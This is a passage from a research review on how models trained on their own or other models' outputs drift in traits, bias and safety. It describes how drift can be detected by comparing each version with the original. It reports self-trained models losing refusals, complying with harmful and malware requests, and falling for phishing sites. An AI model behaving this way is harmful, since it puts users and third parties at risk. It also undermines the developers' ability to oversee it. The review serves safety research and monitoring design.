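The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the main version of the experiment, Roe and colleagues took the preferred answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users consistently preferred the newer model. Each generation started training from the previous generation's weights.

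Under these conditions, superstitious optimism and bliss increased from generation to generation across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. The text generally stayed coherent, though the sentences became very short. When the researchers restarted every generation from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained in one configuration, with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where it stopped after the second generation.

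This design determines the direction of change. Copying a model's answers gives the next model a fixed target, while this version of DPO rewards every way the latest model already differs from the initial one. When each round continues training the previous round's model, its changes add to the earlier ones. The experiment reasonably represents a developer whose users reliably reward some trait, such as flattery. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a model simply keeps learning from its own text.

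### Why a restart favours decay

A fresh copy of the base model has no preference for owls, so it has to acquire the whole preference from limited data and training. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher share a starting point, a small enough step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the full preference. If each student acquires 90 percent of its teacher's preference, then a = 0.9 and the preference fades at the rate seen in the owl lineages. Starting each student from the base model is therefore an effective way to limit a trait the base lacks, but not a bias it already has.

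A continuation removes this pull. Suppose that a model with probabilities p(x) trains on a large, unfiltered sample of its own outputs x, drawn at a temperature of 1. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises the average of log p(x). At the starting point, the slope of that average with respect to any weight is

Σ p(x) × (slope of log p(x)) = Σ (slope of p(x)) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, the first step goes nowhere. What remains is sampling error, which moves the weights at random, plus the effect of any filter, judge or change of temperature. The chain has a close to 1 and nothing to bring it back.

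A steady push of one percentage point per generation would therefore level off in a restart chain but keep adding up in a continuation. After ten generations, with a = 0.9 in the restart chain, the two would differ by only about 3.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise with 60 answers per model.

Vo and colleagues propose repeating their experiment without restarts, under continual preference optimisation, to see whether the owl preference grows. This would change both the starting weights and the training method, so either could cause any growth. Dropping the restarts but keeping plain imitation would isolate the effect of the starting weights. Starting from a model that mentions owls in perhaps 20 percent of its answers would also help, since a preference that starts at 100 percent cannot increase.

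## Social bias and safety behaviour under repeated self-training

Unlike the owl preference, stereotypes and refusals are already present when self-training begins. Pre-trained models associate nursing with women, and developers have taught most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Repeated self-training could strengthen or weaken these tendencies.

### Why sampling keeps a bias steady

Years ago, Google researchers were marking their online translations because they worried that their translation model would train on its own output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines when such a loop amplifies bias. In a hypothetical set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label calls them all nurses. If users post those labels online and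 the next model trains on them, the share of nurses in the data rises. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors makes more mistakes on individual pictures but leaves the share unchanged.

What matters is therefore how far a model's outputs exceed the bias of its training data. Call this excess δ, and suppose that every round adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones to a growing pool. If the pool's bias is D above the human level, the new model-labelled examples are D + δ above it, while the new human ones are at the human level. The pool stops changing when

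D = k(D + δ)/(m + k)

which gives D = kδ/m. The model's own bias is then above the human level by

D + δ = (m + k)δ/m

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the expected excess never passes this limit as long as δ does not grow with the pool. The limit is 5δ if models label 80 percent of the new examples and 2δ if they label half. A model that matches its data perfectly has a δ of zero, so it neither amplifies nor removes the original bias.

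In the gender experiment, an image model labelled the gender of people in activities where 70 percent of the human labels were female. The first model already labelled 90 percent as female, so δ was 20 percentage points and the limit was above 100 percent. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female was 97 percent when most of the labels were model-made and 95 percent when half were. Most of the increase came from the first model, before any feedback. In activities where men were the majority, the labels became more male.

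They also had GPT-2 complete sentences for 13 rounds, with models writing 80 percent of each round's new text. Near-random sampling raised the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, from 0.4 to 0.6. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, raised it from 2.5 to 5.7. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5 percent with sampling and fell to 11.5 percent with beam search, although 23 percent of the original data was toxic. A loop can weaken a tendency as well as strengthen it, depending on whether the tendency is less or more common in the model's output than in its training data.

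### Five rounds of biographies

Proskurina and colleagues looked for the same kind of growth in a language model that writes biographies. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on synthetic biographies. In the "seeded" runs, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of an average biography was human text. In the "few-shot" runs, it received three human biographies as examples and wrote a whole new one.

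After each round, the researchers gave the model human-written biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one. For each profession, they compared the share of correct answers for men's and women's biographies. The "occupation gap" is the square root of the average squared difference between these shares, in percentage points. SoFA measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement depends on the gendered group it mentions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Before the synthetic rounds, the model had an occupation gap of 13.2, a SoFA score of 0.51 and an MMLU score of 42.1.

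| Design | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 5 | SoFA, round 1 | SoFA, round 5 | MMLU, round 1 | MMLU, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, seeded | 15.8 | 19.4 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| Continuation, few-shot | 16.4 | 13.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 40.6 | 24.6 |
| Restart, seeded | 17.5 | 17.9 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 42.2 | 39.1 |
| Restart, few-shot | 16.4 | 18.9 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 41.5 | 37.3 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before quality falls, and call this "fairness collapse". The first round of the seeded runs fits their claim, since the gap grew by 2.7 points in the continuation and 4.3 in the restart while MMLU scores hardly changed. By the fifth round, however, the seeded continuation had lost 59 percent of its margin over guessing on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with their description of performance as "comparatively stable".

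They also point out that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 as bias rose. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows that the synthetic biographies became easier to predict. It doesn't measure how well the model still predicts human writing.

By contrast, the few-shot continuation's gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting value, while its MMLU score dropped to chance level. The fall in the gap may not mean that the model became fairer, because a model that chose professions at random would have no gap, and this model's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 72 percent.

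### What the human-text control shows

A control trained only on human biographies separates the two effects better than the timing does. After five rounds, the control scored 34.6 on MMLU, and the seeded continuation, with one human round and four synthetic ones, scored 33.8. Repeated training on biographies therefore caused nearly all of the knowledge loss, whoever wrote them. The occupation gap was 12.6 in the control and 20.4 in the continuation, so the synthetic text probably caused the growth in bias. The researchers give no SoFA scores for the control, so repeated training alone might explain some of the doubling in that measure.

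Other measures changed little or reversed direction. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences, the seeded continuation gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 57.8 percent of pairs at the start, 61.3 percent after one round and 55.6 percent after five. The untrained base model also scored 55.6 percent. The average difference in predictability between men's and women's biographies grew about as much in the human-text control as in the synthetic runs.

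Nurses and attorneys account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. By the fifth round, the seeded continuation misclassified male nurses as physicians 43 points more often than female nurses, up from 9 points. It misclassified female attorneys as paralegals 49 points more often than male attorneys, up from 21. Both changes follow gender stereotypes. The gap for pastors stayed at about 44 points, and the gap for interior designers shrank.

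Each design was apparently run only once, and chance could matter a lot. In the seeded restart, the gap for nurses was 27 points in the first round, then 15, 8, 49 and 12. Swings this large make it hard to tell whether the overall gap jumped once and settled or was still rising. They also weaken the conclusion that restarts partly protect against bias. The seeded restart ended with a much lower SoFA score than the continuation, but in the few-shot runs the restart ended with the larger occupation gap.

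The sampling temperature could be a simple explanation for the growth in bias in both designs. Proskurina and colleagues used 0.9, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely in every round. If a single token decides between "nurse" and "doctor", and the odds start at two to one, five rounds with no human data would raise the share of nurses from 67 to 76 percent. This is Taori and Hashimoto's argument with a small δ. Repeating the runs at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the bias comes from the lower temperature.

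### From one released model to the next

In the commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), who study human bias, make the much broader claim that biases already compound from one generation of commercial models to the next. In the hiring experiments they cite, people who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences in their decisions. Such decisions then enter the text and feedback that developers use to train the next model.

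The commentary has evidence for the first half of this loop but contains no experiment that follows the whole loop. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite studies in which later models show stronger biases than earlier ones. Successive commercial models differ in size, data and fine-tuning, though, and any of these could be the cause. They also cite work in which language models show stronger biases than people in moral decisions, but a comparison with people does not show whether one generation of models passed the bias to another.

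The commentary's point about hidden bias is more useful for chain experiments. Models that describe African Americans positively when asked directly still assign lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English. According to the commentary, fine-tuning on human preferences reduces the open bias but leaves the hidden bias in place. A chain's answers to direct questions could therefore look stable while its decisions change.

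### Safety lost while learning to code

Refusals can weaken even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had improved themselves by three methods. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. The researchers tested general and coding versions of its 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trains on planning tasks in environments that a language model invented. In SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter model practises using a computer on tasks that become harder as it improves.

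The models were given standard tests before and after self-training, including HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for malicious software. All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models became less safe. SEAgent did worse in most categories of risk, carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicking on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

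Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-weight models, testing safety every ten steps. Safety declined throughout, which they describe as gradual and cumulative erosion. However, some of these models had never been fine-tuned to refuse requests, so their safe answers before self-training were a by-product of pre-training. The decline therefore does not directly measure how well deliberate safety training holds up.

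Further safety training repaired little of the damage. It raised a self-trained 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the level before self-training. If those percentages refer to the 400 HarmBench requests, the gain is 13 answers and could be due to chance. Including safety examples from the start may work better, since *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that as few as 50 were enough to make a reasoning model resist most attacks. Safety can also decline without any change to the weights. A coding agent's refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent when it read strategies distilled from its own past work.

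### Three chatbots and 500 steps

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, later tested models that did refuse reliably. These were small chatbots from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with one to four billion weights, and they initially refused 96 to 99 percent of 520 harmful requests. The researchers trained each chatbot for 500 steps with Absolute-Zero and, separately, with a method in which the model learns mathematics from problems it generates. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, then levelled off at around 70 to 75 percent.

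That curve looks more like an approach to an attractor than a trend. It would result if the remaining distance to the attractor halved about every 115 steps. The steady erosion that Shao and colleagues found might also level off, because their 200 steps cover only the steep part of such a curve, where an approach to an attractor looks like a trend.

Another possible explanation is that refusals levelled off because learning slowed. As a model gets better at its tasks, it gains less reward from further changes, so its weights may move less. If so, a new set of tasks could start the decline again. Continuing the same chains on harder problems would be a simple test.

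Liu and colleagues propose limiting how much training alters the internal features that contribute most to refusals, which make up less than 2 percent of the total. They penalise changes in how these features respond, measured against the original chatbot at every step. They report that this preserves safety better than rewarding safe answers does, with little loss of ability. The method can only protect refusals that depend on the features identified at the start.

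### Training on refusals until they disappear

Tasks such as coding reward helpfulness, which might explain why a model trained on them refuses less. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a similar drop in refusals without any such reward. In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher receives a request plus some extra text, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities from the request alone. The updated student then becomes the next teacher, so each round continues from the last.

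One experiment used 20 harmful requests that two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was harmless, for example a word of praise. In the worst cases, compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4. Mathematics and instruction-following scores stayed intact, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the rise in compliance.

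Having a second model play an approving user also caused harm. Compliance rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent, even though the second model praised refusals and did not pressure the first to comply. Larger models were affected more severely.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the point in training at which the combined score on two safety tests was worst, so their figures show how far safety can decline, not where a chain typically ends. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not reduce safety, but training on some harmless requests that the researchers selected for that purpose did.

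Adding the harmless text to a request left the original models' compliance unchanged or lowered it, so a test of the teacher before training would have found no cause for concern. When a model simply imitates its own samples, the first training step has no average direction. Here, the extra text makes the teacher and student differ, so training pushes the weights toward the teacher every time. The effect of the same text can also change as the weights change, which makes behaviour after one round a poor guide to behaviour after ten.

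### Does the base model explain both?

Refusals may seem similar to the owl preference, because developers also add them by fine-tuning a pre-trained model that would otherwise answer most requests. On this view, both chains lose what fine-tuning added and return to the pre-trained model's behaviour.

But the owl chains used restarts, which built the pull into the procedure. The self-trained chatbots continued from their latest weights, and nothing in the procedure brought the pre-trained model back, so any pull would have to come from the weights. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and that later training easily erodes it. This is plausible, but eroding safety training is different from returning the model to a particular earlier state.

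A return toward pre-training behaviour may contribute to these changes, but it can't fully explain them. The Qwen models without safety fine-tuning became less safe even though they had no refusals from such training to lose. In the self-distillation experiments, whether compliance rose or fell depended on the extra text, although the starting weights and requests were identical. When that text told the model not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

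Gender bias is the result that least fits the idea that chains are drawn to a reference value. The base model's occupation gap was 10.3, and training on human biographies raised it to 13.2. Restart chains drawn to either value should have stayed near it, but their gaps ranged from 14.2 to 19.7. The base model's associations may explain why the errors followed stereotypes, while something else, such as the low temperature, may have made them stronger. The one-trait equation can describe the owl results with only a reference value m and a factor a below 1, but for the gender results it also needs a push c that moves the resting value away from m.

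Restarting the safety experiments from the original chatbot in every generation would help settle the question. That chatbot tends to refuse, so the pull toward the starting model's behaviour that wore away the owls should now preserve the refusals. If the refusals still disappeared, the training text alone would be enough to carry the loss from one model to the next.

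## What small changes in values add up to

The refusal rates of Liu, Fu and Ho's self-trained chatbots fell by 15 to 20 percentage points over 200 steps, an average of at most 0.1 points per step. No practical test could distinguish one step's model from the next, so a developer who compared each version only with the one before it would have found nothing wrong.

### Continuity and overall similarity

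A model's values can be stable in two senses. Continuity means each version's values are close to the previous version's, while overall similarity means the current version's values are close to the original's. Small changes can preserve continuity at every update but eventually leave the model's values far from the original's.

The distinction between connectedness and continuity comes from the philosophy of personal identity. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid imagined a man who, as a young officer, remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he remembers capturing an enemy flag as an officer but has forgotten the flogging. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit uses "connectedness" for direct psychological links such as memories, intentions and lasting desires. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually fades over the years. "Continuity" requires only overlapping chains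 of strong connectedness, so the general is continuous with the boy even if hardly any direct links remain. Parfit thought that both relations matter, but that connectedness matters more.

Overall similarity is a looser standard than Parfit's connectedness, which also requires the right kind of cause. A model trained from scratch would count as similar if it behaved like the original. Similarity is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

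Similarity to the original isn't always desirable, since developers often change a model's values on purpose and the original may have been biased. Distance from the original measures how much has changed, but people still have to judge whether the change is good.

### Fifty updates

Suppose a trait is measured from 0 to 1, such as the share of certain requests a model refuses, and each update typically changes it by 0.02. By the one-trait equation, after 50 updates a random walk is typically 0.02 × √50, or about 0.14, from its starting point. A trend has moved 0.02 × 50 = 1.0, the full length of the scale. With an attractor at the starting point and a = 0.9, the typical distance from that point is 0.02/√(1 − 0.81), or about 0.05.

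| Pattern | Distance after 10 updates | Distance after 50 updates | Size of the 50th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Trend | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Attractor at the start, a = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Attractor 1.0 away, a = 0.98, no noise | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.007 |

If the developer rejects any version that differs from its predecessor by more than 0.1, the first three chains will almost certainly pass all 50 checks. The same limit works much better if the developer measures distance from the original instead. The trend then fails at the sixth update, and about half of all random walks are over the limit at the fiftieth. A chain whose attractor is at the starting point exceeds the limit only about 3 percent of the time.

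In the last row, the attractor is far from the start, so the system becomes stable only after it has changed. By update 150, the trait has moved 95 percent of the way to the attractor, and its steps have shrunk from 0.02 to 0.001. A check on step size is most reassuring at the end, when the model least resembles the original, so stability does not show that the original values have survived.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* may contain a real example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models survey questions about values such as achievement, security and tradition, and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. They report that the answers of later GPT, Qwen and Llama models cluster more tightly, but the centre of the cluster keeps shifting between releases. A model can therefore answer consistently and still differ from its predecessors.

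The evidence that the answers become less spread out is weaker than the evidence that they shift. The narrowing is clearest in plots that begin with GPT-2, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. But in Zhang and colleagues' table, the spread of answers rises from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

### How long a slow trend stays hidden

Suppose that every update adds a steady push d and a random change of typical size s. The push shows clearly once its total effect is about twice the typical random displacement, which takes

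n = 4(s/d)²

updates, or 100 if s is five times d. By then the push has moved the trait by 4s²/d, so a weaker push does more damage before it becomes obvious. With s = 0.02, a push of 0.004 has moved the trait by 0.4 when it shows clearly, after 100 updates. A push of 0.002 takes 400 updates and has moved it by 0.8.

These figures help distinguish a trend from a random walk. A developer checking only whether the model has changed too much can compare it with the original and act on the size of the difference, whatever caused it.

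Comparing with the original model helps even more when the noise comes from the test. Suppose the model changes by exactly d per update, and each comparison of two models has an independent error of typical size s, where s is five times d. Adding up the differences between neighbouring versions also adds up their errors, so the total change takes about 100 updates to reach twice the typical size of the total error. A direct comparison with the original has only one such error, so the change reaches twice its typical size after 10 updates. Comparing each version with its predecessor is still useful for finding the update that caused a sudden jump.

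### Measuring drift

Researchers rarely publish how small a change their tests can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure this for two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan's self-interest test uses a set of questions to check whether a model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need. A second set checks whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third checks whether it refuses harmful requests. A different language model classifies the answers.

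Kaplan first compared each model with itself by having it answer all the questions twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. At the 5 percent level, the self-interest test produced a false alarm in 2 of 40 comparisons, the oversight test in 1 of 40 and the harmful-request test in none. These rates are about what chance predicts or lower. But a developer who ran one such test after each of 50 updates would expect two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed. A threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm across all 50 tests at 5 percent would make the smallest detectable change about 50 percent larger.

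The smallest change that the test could detect 80 percent of the time was about 3 to 11 percentage points for self-interest and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. Suppose a model loses one point per update and that threshold is 8 points. Comparing each version with the previous one would indicate a change about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than for an unchanged model. After eight updates, a comparison with the original would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the total loss of 8 points.

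Most of the noise came from the randomness of the models' own answers, so more questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. The classifier's errors largely cancel if it makes the same ones for both models, which is a reason to keep the classifier fixed as well as the original model used for comparison. The developer has to run the original model again alongside the new one instead of relying on stored scores, because the unmodified Qwen model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between server set-ups.

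Kaplan then fine-tuned both models on medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful answers. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score was only 1.2 points worse when three quarters of the answers were harmful than after training on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points worse. Like the owl preference that disappeared with an empty system prompt, this change was visible only under some settings, so the comparison has to cover every setting that people will use.

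The amount of drift measured also depends on which model is used as the reference. Training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan measured drift against the models trained on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful answers but leaves out this drop in refusals. For cumulative drift, the unmodified model is the better reference. A single overall score can also hide changes. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven traits stayed level while two of them changed.

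The error rates come from a single-author preprint on two small models. Each fine-tuned model differed from its base by a single deliberate change, so nobody has yet tested the instrument on a long chain of small updates.

### Values during one model's training

A single model's values can change quickly and by a large amount during its development. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

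Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, set the model's values early. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, peaking after only 9 percent of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points and the share of neutral answers hardly rose.

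Bhatia and colleagues found that later training on people's preferences rarely changed these values, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express much the same views. However, one of the three methods they tested made the answers on climate change 27 points more supportive.

WildChat also shows how one developer's model can influence another's. Its answers came from GPT-3.5, whose neutral style probably explains why the Llama model became neutral. Training Llama on those answers was, in effect, one generation of a training chain that crossed from OpenAI's models to Meta's.

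In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training examples from 0 to 100 percent. On the topics covered in training, the models favoured the group with the larger share more strongly than the training data did. The models matched the data much more closely when they reasoned before answering. If the more lopsided answers became the next model's training data, the imbalance would presumably grow from one generation to the next.

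A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the preference, however strong it was at first. Direct preference optimisation retained more of it and sometimes needed a clear majority of opposing examples to restore the balance. Supervised fine-tuning therefore largely erases earlier changes, which should limit how much they build up, while direct preference optimisation lets them persist.

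Two models with similar values can also differ in how easily those values can be overridden. When the researchers tried to override a Republican preference as the model answered, 2 percent of answers flipped in models that had the preference from the first training stage, compared with 10 percent in models that had started out neutral. Comparing ordinary answers would not reveal this difference. Student models also picked up the preferences from teacher data that contained no explicit opinion questions.

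### Values across successive releases

Released models change by far more than 0.02 from one version to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions of four openly available model families on truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points per release, compared with 2.2 expected from sampling noise alone, and 47.5 percent of the changes were for the worse.

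The scores that Fan and colleagues publish also allow a rough test for the patterns in the fifty-update example. The test divides the average change over two releases by the average change over one. The ratio should be 2 for a trend, about 1.4 for a random walk, and close to 1 if scores scatter around a fixed value.

| Model family | Average change, one release | Average change, two releases | Ratio |
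|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 8.6 | 16.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma | 8.3 | 14.1 | 1.7 |
| Mistral | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen | 11.3 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| All four | 8.0 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

The overall ratio is close to that of a random walk, but only because it averages families that behaved very differently. Yi's changes were close to a steady trend, mostly of rising scores, while Qwen's second change often reversed its first. With five tests per family, much of this difference could be due to chance. The tests measure ability as well as values, and some models grew larger between releases.

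Commercial models also moved in different directions. Ford, Van Doren and Dix of the data company Appen sent the same 726 hostile prompts to two releases from each of four model families (*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). The share that obtained a harmful answer rose from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 27 percent for GPT-5, and from 9 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19 percent for Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 percent for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39 to 34 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models.

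Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones', so different standards may have contributed, although a difference in strictness alone would not move families in opposite directions. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found a similar reversal within one family. In three runs per model, attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time on Gemma 2, 34 percent on Gemma 3 and 12 percent on Gemma 4.

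Despite these changes, the four families that Ford and colleagues tested kept the same order from safest to least safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise found that refusals differ less between generations of one family than between families. For example, the rate of unnecessary refusals on one test rose only from 6.6 to 8.6 percent between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The developers' training methods seem to keep each family near its own level of caution.

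*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) offers one hint of a common direction. It found that, for every provider it studied, larger and more capable models were further from people's average moral judgements. But it compared models by size and ability rather than over time, and it doesn't show that earlier models' outputs caused the difference.

Values may also change without a new release. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

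### How closed is real development?

Models now produce much of the data used to train later models. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers at first had to rely on people for good example answers and comparisons, then turned to synthetic data as models improved because it is much cheaper. Anthropic disclosed in *Claude's new constitution*, in January 2026, that Claude uses the company's written principles to create training conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers, all of which can help train future versions. Anthropic has also experimented with training on synthetic stories and documents about who Claude is.

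Models also contribute to the research itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a growing share of AI development is delegated to AI systems, but that a system able to develop its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable. If one did exist, each Claude could build the next without human involvement, according to a company statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Code affects a model's values less directly than example answers or rankings do, though code that selects training data could still affect those values.

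The case against gradual drift is that this process differs from a closed chain. Developers still add human-written text, expert work and user feedback. They usually pre-train a new base model for a major release, so no weights carry over. Written principles give every version the same target, and pre-release tests can catch a model that misses it. Work by Bhatia's and Liu's groups suggests that supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen data can reset a model's values quickly. The releases also moved in different directions, which would be surprising if reusing model-made text pushed them all the same way.

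The reason to expect drift is that each of these safeguards has gaps. New web text is partly machine-written, and user feedback may reward the same trait, such as flattery, in every release. Outside data would limit the resulting change but not remove it. Tests before release cover only some traits and may miss a loss as small as a few points.

Written principles depend on how the current model interprets them, and developers also revise them. Anthropic said in 2026 that its approach had changed significantly since 2023. Even if each revision stays close to the last, the principles can drift over many revisions. Comparing each new version with the first edition as well as the previous one would reveal this drift, and people could then decide whether they still agree with the changes.

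For now, the case against drift in the leading models is stronger than the case for it, because each release takes in so much from outside and developers make large deliberate changes. But the release studies could hardly have detected a slow drift. A drift of one point per release, among other changes of about eight points, would take roughly 4 × 8², or 256, releases to show clearly. A controlled comparison would be much faster. A developer could train two copies of the same release, one with rankings from the previous model and one with rankings from people, and compare both with an archived original.
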